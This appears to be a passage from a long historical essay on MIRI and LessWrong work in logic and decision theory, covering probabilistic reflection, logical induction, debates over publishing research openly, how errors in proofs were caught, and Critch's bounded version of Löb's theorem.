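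Demski and Slepnev worried that the one-way principle was too weak, and Slepnev asked whether closed intervals, which include their endpoints, would allow both directions. Yudkowsky answered that they had tried closed intervals a fair bit without success. Christiano showed that the principle implies a partial converse, in which P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive, if P gives any positive probability to the statement that it is. He was happy to accept the remaining error, since he never relied on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he wrote code. Slepnev would have liked a proof that nothing better was possible.

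A commenter asked why not assign probability 1 to every provable statement, 0 to every refutable statement and 1/2 to everything else. Another replied with three statements about sets: the axiom of choice is false; the axiom is true and the continuum hypothesis is false; both are true. The standard axioms without choice settle none of the three, so each would get 1/2. But exactly one of them must hold, so their probabilities should add up to 1 rather than 1.5.

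Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, found that under the one-way principle, the sentence "my probability is below 1" must have probability 1, which makes it false, so P is certain of a false sentence. Christiano replied that P can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal amount, which is enough here to change whether the sentence is true. He added that although P is certain of each separate instance of the reflection principle, it gives probability 0 to the statement that the principle always holds. I think this was the most serious limitation for MIRI's purposes, because an agent that wants to approve a successor needs a general reason to trust it. Yudkowsky had already warned in his post that nobody had shown that the result removed the Löbian obstacle.

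Drescher tested whether an agent could use P to make decisions. Let G be "my probability is below 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take it. But Drescher described a P that seemed to meet every requirement and still led the agent to take B. This P assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B and 0 to it choosing A, so the reflection principle barely limits the probabilities P can assign conditional on A. If G is more likely than not conditional on A, A's expected payoff falls below 5, and the agent takes B as predicted. Fallenstein had run into similar cases and concluded that the principle was too weak to support this form of updateless decision theory.

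Some readers doubted that any of this mattered for AI. One argued that writing down the wrong goal was a much greater danger than invalid deductions. Another asked why people should solve the problem, when an AI that cared about its goals would refuse to modify itself until it had found a safe way. Christiano answered that developers might well build systems that modify themselves successfully in practice without anyone understanding whether or why their goals would stay fixed. The thread also included a quarrel with a critic whom Yudkowsky had banned from the SL4 mailing list years earlier.

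The draft also reached mathematicians outside the group. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, posted about it on Google+ and then on his blog, and one LessWrong reader was pleased to see that he and Gowers seemed interested. Google has since closed Google+, so parts of that discussion survive only where others mentioned them. According to the *Walkthrough* post, Baez thought the condition that contradictions get probability 0 was unnecessary.

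That doubt led readers to find a gap in the paper. The *Walkthrough* post first agreed with Baez, then questioned whether the three conditions for coherence were enough. A reader tried to prove that P(p and q) equals P(q and p) and got stuck, because none of the conditions allows swapping p and q. Several others also failed. One of them traced the problem to a step in the paper's proof that assumed without proof that logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

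An easy repair is to add the condition that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, which makes Baez right about the other condition. For a contradiction q, the addition rule gives P(q) = P(q and q) + P(q and not q). Both sentences on the right are equivalent to q, so P(q) = 2P(q), and P(q) must be 0. The gap does not affect the main result, but it had apparently gone uncorrected through the workshop, Baez's discussion and the long thread in March.

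Although the review was public, MIRI already knew many of the reviewers. It had listed Fallenstein, Armstrong and Qiaochu Yuan, who also commented, as participants in its April workshop. Slepnev had sent his points to two of the authors before posting them. But MIRI did not pick tickli or the reader who tried to swap p and q, and both found things the invited people had missed.

Christiano presented the work at Harvard that October, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). Outsiders also worked on it at their own meetings. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) came out of a workshop in Seattle, one of a group of local workshops called MIRIx. The workshop's host had taken notes on the draft a year earlier and wanted a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, to find out what happens to sentences like "this sentence is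 probably true".

### From random theories to logical induction

Nobody could compute Christiano's P, so researchers still needed a method that a reasoner could carry out, even slowly. Demski had published one proposal in 2012. You draw sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keep each one that is consistent with those you already have. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the resulting theory. Christiano told Demski in the March thread that people at MIRI had been discussing the same ideas at the time.

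Christiano brought a problem with Demski's method to MIRI's sixth workshop, in December 2013. Suppose you learn that some property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. If you pick an arbitrary number n in that range and know nothing else about it, Q(n) should have probability 0.9, but the method gives roughly 0.5.

*Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) presented seven short notes on LessWrong, which participants had written during the workshop and in the days after it. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. Posting the notes quickly let readers object while the problem was still fresh. One reader argued that the note on Christiano's problem contained an elementary mistake. On this reader's account, if we learn that exactly one of three statements a, b and c is true, each should get probability 1/3, because the three cases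 are equally likely. The note's calculation settled a first, by the toss of a fair coin, and so gave it 1/2.

The note's writer accepted that this was possible, "given how rushed I was writing it", and gave a better example. In it, q is the statement "exactly one of a, b and c is true". The process settles a first, then q, then b, then c, tossing a fair coin whenever both answers are still consistent. Among the outcomes where q is true, a is the true statement half the time, and b and c a quarter of the time each. So the method favours whichever of the three it reaches first, even if you handle the new information correctly. Another reader called the example "surprisingly clarifying" but remained unsure that the effect would matter once you considered all the theories the process might produce.

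Scott Garrabrant later wrote about the same question on the Agent Foundations Forum, and in 2015 he, Demski and others published an algorithm that handles one form of it. When the truth values of a sequence of statements look like tosses of a biased coin, the probabilities the algorithm assigns to them approach the coin's bias. In September 2016 Garrabrant and others at MIRI published a much more general answer, logical induction.

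Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which anyone can buy or sell a share, and the reasoner may change its prices every day. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day. It must run in polynomial time, which means its running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

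This resembles an old argument for the laws of probability, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But avoiding every such set of bets would require knowing all of mathematics at once. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited exploitation by traders whose computing time is also limited, so it can be wrong at first and improve.

If 90% of the statements in a sequence are true and a trader could detect no other pattern in them, the criterion requires their prices to approach 90 cents. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share in each and gain an average of 40 cents per share.

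It also deals with the sentence from the first workshop, which becomes "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price stays well below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit, while if it stays well above, the sentence is false and sellers profit, so over time the price has to approach 50 cents. Christiano and his co-authors had shown that suitable probabilities exist. Garrabrant and his colleagues gave an algorithm that produces them, though it is far too slow to use.

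The December discussion supplied a test that any good theory would have to pass, and the idea of a market came later. Only drafts and occasional forum posts document the steps in between.

### Arguments for and against closed work

The argument for secrecy that contributors debated most was that the results might be dangerous. Yudkowsky had written that a working theory of how an AI can reason about and modify itself would also be a theory of how to build one, and he called such a theory a "weapon of math destruction". He was willing to explain the problem in public, but not necessarily the solutions. A member of the decision theory list was unconvinced, because researchers already had idealised models of perfect learning and perfect agency, and these had not helped much with building real systems.

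Others thought decision theory itself carried some risk. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, might fail because it uses the wrong decision theory. People trying to build practical versions didn't seem to have noticed, so publishing the right theory could help them. One contributor had mostly given up decision theory because it seemed to help dangerous projects as much as safe ones. The opposing view was that the group's ideas were still too feeble to be dangerous and that the community was too weak to cut itself off, though it should probably turn to secrecy later. Those who were worried answered that the group made up a large share of the people working on decision theory for AI, so its choices might matter more than people assumed.

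Supporters of open work argued that a problem this hard needed as many people as possible looking at it, and that somebody in a hurry to build an AI would have little use for the mathematics anyway. One reader thought science was almost impossible to do alone or in secret. A LessWrong user who might have worked on these problems complained that heavy-handed moderation had already driven away one of the site's most technical members, and that being watched turned the subject from fun into work.

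Fallenstein gave a more practical reason for a separate forum, the time it took to explain results to strangers. Polymath gives this some support, since a small core did most of the work even though anyone could join. But open participation meant that Gowers didn't have to guess in advance who would be useful. A workshop that recruited olympiad stars would probably not have invited a Polymath participant like Jason Dyer, who was a schoolteacher.

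Polymath also kept its failed attempts public so that later researchers could read them, whereas Yudkowsky's post covered the failed versions from MIRI's first workshop in one sentence. Anyone who later wanted to strengthen the reflection principle could learn from the thread that closed intervals hadn't worked, but only because Slepnev had asked.

Despite the fear of dangerous results, MIRI published its main work of those years, on the definition of truth and logical induction, in full. In November 2018, a few weeks after the Alignment Forum's full launch, it announced that it would keep most new research private by default.

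## How mistakes were found and corrected

One argument for working in public is that strangers will notice your mistakes. This can be checked against LessWrong's old threads, which record who objected to what and how the authors replied. Readers often found a mistake within days, but some wrong results went uncorrected for months after people had congratulated their authors.

### Checking Slepnev's proof

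When Slepnev posted his proof that two programs can cooperate by finding proofs about each other, readers could check it only by examining his reasoning, because the programs would have taken too long to run. In the comments under *AI cooperation in practice*, he guessed that the programs would need to find a proof with a length of about 10,000, which would mean trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Another commenter estimated that a home computer could search up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500.

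Slepnev's programs stop searching at a fixed limit on proof length, so he had to keep track of the length of every proof in his argument. Dai asked whether the last proof might exceed the limit however high it was set. Slepnev had only a "very rough" answer. He thought the proofs grew with the number of symbols needed to write the limit down, not with the limit itself. Writing 10¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only a few characters, so he could raise the limit enormously while barely lengthening the proofs.

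Dai then got stuck on the opening line, where Slepnev used the diagonal lemma to get a statement that refers to itself. The textbook lemma produces a formula of arithmetic, and Dai couldn't see how to turn it into the program code that the rest of the proof needed. Slepnev answered with code that builds the statement by quining, and admitted that he had assumed quining and the lemma were the same thing. The difference matters here because, as another commenter noted, the lemma alone doesn't limit the statement's length, while quining keeps it short. The proof still held, with a better justification for its first step.

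The question about lengths was still open in 2012, when Slepnev posted sections of his draft paper. The draft gives each program a proof of at most N symbols that it cooperates under the right conditions, and combines two of these into a proof of 2N symbols. A reader pointed out that joining them takes some extra symbols, and that Slepnev was assuming an efficient way of writing proofs, which not every formal system has. Slepnev accepted both points. He said he would have to state the assumption explicitly, and that it might be simpler to claim only that the combined length can be computed from N. Critch's theorem about programs with limited resources came out in 2016, six years after Dai first asked.

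### Truth and provability

Many of the objections in the 2010 thread were wrong, often for the same reason. One reader argued that if both programs are about to return 0, each should detect that their outputs match and return 1 instead. But the programs act only on what they can prove, and neither can prove that the other's proofs are correct, which the argument requires. Slepnev had to explain this to the same reader two or three times. He added that a program with the reader's change would always return 1 and therefore cooperate with everybody.

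Someone asked what the program in Slepnev's post does against an opponent that always defects. You can show from outside the program that it defects too, because if it cooperated, it would have found a proof that both players make the same move, and that proof would be wrong. The program can't use this argument itself, even though the argument is much shorter than the program's limit on proof length, because it assumes that everything the program proves is true. Two readers asked Slepnev to move this explanation into the post, since this was where people got stuck.

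The people explaining the work made mistakes too. One reader asked why the same method couldn't show that a program returns 2. Slepnev replied that the system would have to prove its own consistency. Someone else pointed out that this isn't quite true of a search with a length limit, because a system can check that no proof up to the limit reaches a contradiction. Slepnev called this a good catch and weakened his claim to say that no short proof of this kind exists. A reader found a related fault in Nesov's scheme for exploiting opponents that always cooperate. The reply called it "a bit disturbing" that nobody had found it earlier, and Nesov's comment now opens with a warning.

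The longest dispute was with a commenter who argued that the answer to the puzzle depended on how the program checks proofs. He cited Tarski's theorem on truth to argue that a proof checker can recognise only some correct proofs. Others answered that checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is hard. One person wrote "Please give up", and a graduate student in mathematics told him that he had misapplied both Gödel and Tarski.

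But part of his complaint was fair. Slepnev posed the puzzle without specifying which formal system the programs use, and that system has to be strong enough to reason about what programs do. One of the people arguing with the critic conceded this in an edit to their reply. Slepnev stated explicitly in his 2012 draft that the system must include Peano arithmetic.

### What the votes measured

A reader of the 2010 thread complained that uninformed criticisms had scores of 1 or 2, even after someone had refuted them, while the accurate replies had 0 or 1. The reader asked people to vote up only comments they were sure they understood. Another participant had noticed the problem a day earlier but said nothing, and had avoided downvoting the critics for fear of being biased. The complaint now ends with a note that the scores are "mostly corrected". The correction came only after someone objected,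 and the scores had differed by only a vote or two.

Votes also reflected what people thought of each other's manners. One commenter argued that a program that was just "return 1" was a legitimate answer to the puzzle, and the scores on his comments fell as low as −3. When he asked why, someone gave him a long list of guesses, including that he had missed the point of the exercise and that readers had missed his joke. Two others then voted his comments up, partly because they disliked seeing people downvoted for asking. A newcomer could not have told from the resulting score whether the commenter was right.

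Researchers have used votes to measure the quality of mathematics. In *Collaborative Problem Solving*, Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut (2014) studied which kinds of contribution improve answers on MathOverflow, using 150 research questions with a total of 737 contributions. At least three coders with some university mathematics rated how far each contribution did each of five things, such as revising an answer or pointing out a fault in one. The researchers then compared these ratings with hourly changes in the score of each question's best answer over the first two days.

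| Kind of contribution | Share of questions with at least one | Effect on the best score in the same hour | Effect two hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising an answer | 42.7% | +0.51 | not tested |
| Extending an answer | 22.0% | +0.43 | not tested |
| Providing information | 91.3% | +0.35 | not tested |
| Clarifying the question | 38.0% | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| Critiquing an answer | 45.3% | no clear effect | +0.08 |

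The best answer's score rose by only 0.06 points in an average hour, so most of these effects are large by comparison. Criticism helped a little, after a delay, probably because it doesn't improve an answer until somebody acts on it. One professor the researchers interviewed called his first attempt at an answer a "B minus paper" and said the comments led him to rewrite it as an A minus.

Criticizing the question could matter as much as criticizing an answer. When a user asked whether the theory of categories is decidable (roughly, whether a computer could settle every statement in it), the first people to respond said that the question had no precise meaning yet. Two professors argued for a few hours about how to state it, then posted equivalent solutions to the general case. A third professor, who had the right expertise, settled the specific case a day later. While the first two were arguing,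 nobody could tell whether the earliest answer was good enough, which fits the dip in scores after a clarification.

All five kinds of contribution together explained only 3.3% of the variation in scores. A busy hour may also raise scores by bringing in more voters as well as better mathematics. Votes are a more reasonable measure of quality on MathOverflow than they would have been on LessWrong, because so many MathOverflow voters are mathematicians.

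### A result that failed for three players

Slepnev had made a more ambitious claim in *Freaky Fairness*, a post about games in which any number of players win money that they can share. Each player submits a program that can read all the other programs. Slepnev's program treats exact copies of itself as friends. If everyone is a friend, they play for the largest total and split it according to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each player the average of what they add to the groups they might join. If some players submit a different program, the friends play to hold those players down to their "security value", the most they can guarantee themselves as a group.

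He argued that no player or group of players could gain by submitting a different program, because outsiders never get more than their security value and he believed the Shapley value always gives a group at least that much. The result would have been remarkable because it covered every game of this type. He had hesitated to post it, but decided that "many eyes will be more likely to spot" any mistakes.

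Readers improved the post by asking for clearer wording, and Slepnev removed a remark that one of them had shown to be confused. The conversation then moved on to chess computers, Go and whether philosophy could be turned into an algorithm. Nobody questioned the step about the Shapley value, and Slepnev was still treating the method as sound in the 2010 thread on cooperation.

In January 2011 a user called benelliott refuted the claim in *Freaky unfairness* with a counterexample. Three players each nominate somebody, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. Any two players can guarantee themselves the $300 by nominating the same person. Under the Shapley value, each player gets $100, so any two get $200 between them. Two players can therefore submit a different program, take $150 each and leave the third with nothing.

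No other division of the money would work either. If each of the three possible pairs received at least $300, the pairs' totals would add up to at least $900. That sum counts every player twice, so the players would need at least $450 between them.

Slepnev replied that he had been "unbelievably stupid". He had known about this game but had never tried his method on it. The earlier readers' silence had made benelliott's correct objection harder to raise. He was surprised that none of the smart people commenting on the original post had noticed the problem, and took this as a sign that he was quite possibly wrong.

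Another reader then pointed out that a player who switches alone still gains nothing, so the programs form an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Only the stronger claim about groups fails. benelliott added that nothing could satisfy that claim in a game like this, because whatever the players do, some group gets less than it could guarantee itself. This problem doesn't arise with two players, because the Shapley value gives each of them what they could guarantee alone plus half of what they gain by cooperating, so neither has a reason to leave.

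### Valid proofs that mislead an agent

The next problem affected the version of updateless decision theory that Slepnev had made precise in 2011. Checking the proofs line by line would not have exposed it, because the proofs were valid. Slepnev's agent has access to its own code and the code of its world. It searches for proofs of statements like "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u", then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved.

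Suppose that the agent can take either $5 or $10, and that the search turns up proofs of these two statements before any others:

- If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5.
- If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing.

The agent takes the $5. The statement about the $10 is true, even though it looks false, because in logic "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. The agent made P false by choosing not to take the $10.

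This shows only that the story is consistent. To show that such a proof can exist, suppose the agent is written to look for these two proofs first and take the $5 if it finds them. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. If PA proves S, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. If the agent takes the $5, it doesn't take the $10, so S is true.
3. Both steps follow from the agent's code, so PA proves □S → S.
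4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. PA also proves the obvious statement that taking the $10 pays $10. The two statements about the $10 don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take it. People call proofs like that of S "spurious".

Fallenstein was the first to see that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, according to Slepnev's post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Nesov and LaVictoire asked for a formal example, and Slepnev posted one on 25 March 2012. In it, someone else gives the agent a proof that a certain action is best. The agent checks that the proof is valid and acts on it, so whoever chooses the proof can make the agent choose badly. Slepnev had also shown on the decision theory list that a spurious proof could fool an agent someone else had designed, and its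 designer conceded the point on LessWrong. In August 2014 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote up the problem in a technical report for MIRI, with theorems about how agents behave when they know too much about themselves.

The same property of Löb's theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate causes the failure here. Whether the result is good depends on which statement the programmer wrote the program to look for.

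### Playing chicken with the universe

The usual fix is a rule that contributors called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

The agent should never have to use this seemingly perverse rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if everything PA proves is true, PA doesn't prove that. PA can't prove S either, because S and the obvious statement about the $10 together imply that the agent won't take it. The agent is left with the sensible statements and takes the $10. An agent with a limit on proof length has to make this first search long enough to cover any proof that could mislead it later.

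But the chicken rule can also cause problems. Suppose that action 2 always has a middling outcome, while action 1 has the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent won't take it and the best outcome otherwise. PA proves no such thing about an agent that plays chicken, so action 1 should be the right choice. But PA can prove that the agent would take action 1 only because of the chicken rule, which applies only if the agent finds a proof that it won't take action 1. Since such a proof would make the outcome the worst one, PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and the agent takes action 2.

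Garrabrant had informally conjectured that proof lengths could help separate real consequences of an action from spurious ones. The forum post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample that uses another choice between 5 and 10. Action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof that doing so yields 10.

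To find that proof, PA would in effect have to prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. The agent therefore takes action 2. The same reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. But PA is consistent, and most people would say that the payoff from action 1 would have been 10. The post argues that this intuition is right and that the provable statement isn't a real consequence of the action. Nobody had a definition of a "real" consequence to check this against, so readers could show that a proposed rule gave an odd answer, but they had to rely on intuition to decide whether the answer was wrong.

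### Errors among mathematicians

The main survey of research on Polymath, *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020), has no figures on how often participants made mistakes or how long the mistakes lasted. It describes studies of leadership, explanation, argument and much else. Errors come up mainly in a comparison between Polymath and the partnership of G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, two Cambridge mathematicians of the early twentieth century. Both collaborations tolerated errors, dead ends and failures to understand.

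Pease and colleagues also caution that, because the threads are public, such a study might reveal that one participant had made many of the mistakes, and publishing that might be undiplomatic. The nearest figure is Martin and Pease's 37 per cent for MathOverflow, but that is the share of discussions in which somebody corrected an error, so it can't be compared with LessWrong's record.

One famous case shows how quickly a mistake can be found and corrected. In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. If he had been right, PA would have proved every statement, and the LessWrong results about programs searching for proofs in PA would have been worthless. In the comments of the n-Category Café, a group blog, Terence Tao objected to how Nelson had used a theorem about the complexity of strings. The mathematician Daniel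 Tausk found the error independently. Nelson defended his argument at first, then agreed with Tao and withdrew the claim, all within a week. Few errors get this kind of attention, but Nelson was well known and his claim was astonishing, so some of the best mathematicians read it at once.

### The natural latents proof

A recent case on LessWrong took longer, although the authors had offered money for a solution and could test their claims on a computer. John Wentworth and David Lorell study what they call natural latents, as part of an attempt to explain why different minds arrive at the same concepts. A LessWrong reader illustrated the idea with a bathroom. The temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. It is a natural latent if these conditions roughly hold:

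- Once you know the temperature, the mirror tells you nothing more about your skin.
- Once you know the state of the mirror, your skin tells you nothing more about the temperature, and the same is true with the mirror and skin exchanged.

The room's exact temperature is a "stochastic" latent because you can't read it off the mirror. A "deterministic" latent, such as whether the room is warm enough to fog the mirror, is one you could work out almost exactly from either observation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that satisfies the conditions about as well.

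On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted *$500 Bounty Problem*, which offered a reward for a proof. One reader replied with a case where several candidate latents had errors more than five times as large as the original's. The numbers matched across two language models, but the reader had not checked them in any detail. On 22 August, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and closed the bounty. Commenters congratulated them and asked what the result made possible.

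The proof depended on a theorem from another post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Under this theorem, if a latent violates the redundancy conditions by at most ε, then replacing it with a random draw that depends on only one of the two observations gives a new latent that violates them by at most 9ε. Wentworth and Lorell proved this in two main steps. They scaled all the errors down by making the latent a meaningless constant most of the time, then used an approximation that works when two probability distributions are nearly equal.

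The scaling step doesn't make the approximation valid. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.1 under one distribution and 0.4 under the other. Scaling both down by a factor of a thousand gives 0.0001 and 0.0004. The difference is now tiny, but one probability is still four times the other, and the approximation needs their ratio to be close to 1. One reader had come close to finding this error. They were suspicious of the scaling step, which they wrote "feels like magic", but thought everything else made sense. The person who replied agreed that the technique felt powerful and described how they had come up with it.

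Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the error about eight weeks after the announcement. They had meant to try for the bounty, but the claimed proof appeared just before they started, so they worked through it for practice and to improve the bound. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they wrote that they needed about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to be sure of it. They had a numerical counterexample in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. One of them was at first convinced this was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for the bug in his code.

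Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples themselves and had also dismissed them as numerical error. The computer search in their original post found a worst-case factor of about 8, just inside the bound they had proved.

They investigated the objection publicly, in numbered updates under Harwood and Gillen's comment. At first they doubted that the flaw was fatal, because the neglected terms shrink as you scale the errors down. But the terms they had kept shrink just as fast, so the neglected ones always matter. By the next update they were convinced. They then found that the factor could be made as large as you like, so no looser bound would save the theorem. Soon afterwards they gave an over 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory. Later updates included a new conjecture, a counterexample to its most general form, and a proof of one useful case,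 worked out with help from a language model.

On 31 October, Lorell (2025) proved a similar theorem with a different measure of error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The original theorem used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weights each outcome by its probability under one of the two distributions being compared. As a commenter explained, an outcome that is rare under that distribution barely counts, even if it is common under the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes both distributions into account. With this measure, each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the original latent's errors.

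Lorell's numerical tests of the new bound all passed. A reader also had Claude write a program to search for counterexamples. It found none, but the reader admitted they had not read the code. This numerical evidence is weak, because a numerical search had also seemed to support the false theorem. The main support for the new theorem is its proof, which is short enough to read in one sitting.

The August post now carries a notice that one step in its proof was invalid and that its authors couldn't repair it. According to the list of links under the original post, they posted a new proof on 11 August 2026, almost a year after the first.

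### Which mistakes readers missed

LessWrong readers were good at catching mistakes that they could find by working through a small example or comparing a theorem with its proof. Dai's button problem and the three-player game each fit in a paragraph. Anyone who read the theorem literally could see the missing prime mark in the draft on probability and truth. Readers were also good at correcting each other's misunderstandings of Gödel and Löb, although this took up a large part of the 2010 thread and some of it was unkind.

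Readers were much worse at questioning steps that looked routine. These included Slepnev's use of the Shapley value, the probability draft's assumption that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and Wentworth and Lorell's use of a standard approximation where it doesn't work. People reading the posts for new ideas had little reason to stop at the parts that seemed familiar. Two of the three faults were found because someone tried to use the material. One reader wanted to derive a simple fact about "p and q", and Harwood and Gillen wanted a better bound.

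More readers would not necessarily have helped. Many people had read the draft on probability before anyone noticed the gap in its conditions. Two people spent about 20 hours finding the fault in the natural latents proof, far longer than most people spend on a post before commenting. No one can say how many mistakes remain, since a post that nobody built on may never have had a reader who worked through it.

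## What counted as a proof

One step in the work on cooperation by proof looked routine but remained unproven for years, as the people who took it acknowledged in print. Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some limit. Slepnev wrote his 2010 argument for programs with a limit on proof length and kept rough track of the lengths. The workshop group that took up the problem in 2013 dropped the limits.

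### The bait-and-switch

Barasz and colleagues described a player both as a program that reads its opponent's code and always gives an answer, and as a formula of arithmetic that counts as cooperating if it is true. You could in principle run the program, but they found proofs about such programs "difficult and untidy" because such proofs depend on delicate bounds on proof length. So they used programs to motivate the work and proved their theorems about formulas.

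They called this a "bait-and-switch". They justified it by saying that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length are "well-known among logicians", but gave no reference. They wrote that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for real programs, and that interested readers could construct these for themselves.

The difficulty is with one of the three facts behind Löb's theorem, that if PA proves A, it also proves that it proves A. Without a limit on proof length, the second proof can be any length. With a limit of k symbols, A might have a proof that just fits, but the proof that this proof exists has to describe it, so it may be too long. Raising k doesn't obviously help, because the program's code mentions k, so statements about the program mention it too, and their proofs get longer as k rises. If you write numbers as textbooks often do, with 5 as a zero and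 five successor signs, a statement that mentions k is more than k symbols long, so the program can never reach a proof of it.

Dai had asked Slepnev about exactly this in 2010. A general answer had to show that the limit grows faster than the proofs.

### Löb's theorem with a limit

Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, gave that answer six years later. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) treated the case of real programs as an open question, though the workshop group had not described it that way. Critch credited Christiano, a member of that group, with believing that such a result should exist.

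Critch's proof system must be able to express any computable function and to write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. The second requirement makes Slepnev's "very rough" reply to Dai precise. The system must also allow abbreviations, which addresses a reader's 2012 complaint that joining two proofs takes extra symbols. With abbreviations, if "A implies B" has a proof of length a, and A has a proof of length b, then B has a proof of length at most a + b + c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the lengths of A and B.

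Another quantity, E(n), measures the length of a proof that a proof exists. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, then E(n) symbols are enough to prove that it has one.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit. Critch's theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(C log k) for every constant C. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

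The proof follows the usual one for Löb's theorem, but limits the length of every proof it mentions. It uses two further limits, g(k) and h(k), chosen so that g(k) grows faster than log k, h(k) grows faster than E(g(k)), and f(k) grows faster than both.

1. Build a sentence S(k) that is equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof within g(k) symbols, then p(k)". A single proof of this equivalence covers every k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols.
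2. Suppose S(k) has a proof within g(k) symbols. The system can prove that fact within h(k) symbols. Joining the pieces gives a proof of p(k) with about g(k) + h(k) + log k symbols, which is below f(k) once k is large.
3. By assumption, a proof of p(k) within f(k) symbols makes p(k) true. So if S(k) has a proof within g(k) symbols, p(k) holds. But that is what S(k) asserts, so the system has now proved S(k) for every large k.
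4. The proof in step 3 has a fixed length, so applying it to a particular k takes only about log k symbols, which is below g(k) for large k. S(k) therefore does have a proof within g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is k. The theorem then applies as long as E(C log k) grows more slowly than k. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in proof systems built for easy checking. With a limit of 10¹⁰⁰, which has 333 binary digits, the overhead would then be some multiple of 333. He based this expectation on the efficiency of known encodings and did not fully prove it, but the condition would hold even if E(n) were n¹⁰, though not if it were 2ⁿ.

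A second theorem covers two programs written by different people. Each must cooperate whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates no longer than the program's own limit plus an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code. The allowance is there because proofs about long programs tend to be long. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of seven times the square of the opponent's length is enough. The two programs will then cooperate whenever both limits are above some threshold, even if the limits differ and the programs are in different languages.

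Neither theorem gives a value for the threshold, so neither can be used to check Slepnev's guess of about 10,000 symbols. They do settle the question of principle, on which people were often misled by intuition. Critch had put the FairBot match to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them, like Critch himself, got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a later version in 2019, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites alongside the workshop paper.

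### Proving that a search fails

Critch thought it seemed inevitable that the other agents in the workshop paper would have limited versions too. PrudentBot is a harder case than FairBot, though. FairBot cooperates because its search for a proof succeeds, but PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot before cooperating with it, and FairBot defects there only because its search for a proof fails.

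*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) explains a difficulty with bounded proof searches. There are only finitely many proofs of up to k symbols, so the system can always prove that a search failed, by checking them all if necessary. But that proof of failure may be longer than k symbols.

To see this, consider a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proved statement false. So the search fails and the program defects. Now suppose the system could always prove, within the same k symbols, which move follows a failed search like this one. Then there would be a proof of at most k symbols that the program defects, and the search would have found it, which contradicts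 its failure.

How much longer the proof of failure has to be depends on how briefly the system can prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. It can prove this for any n, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above zero. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether about n symbols are enough is an open question.

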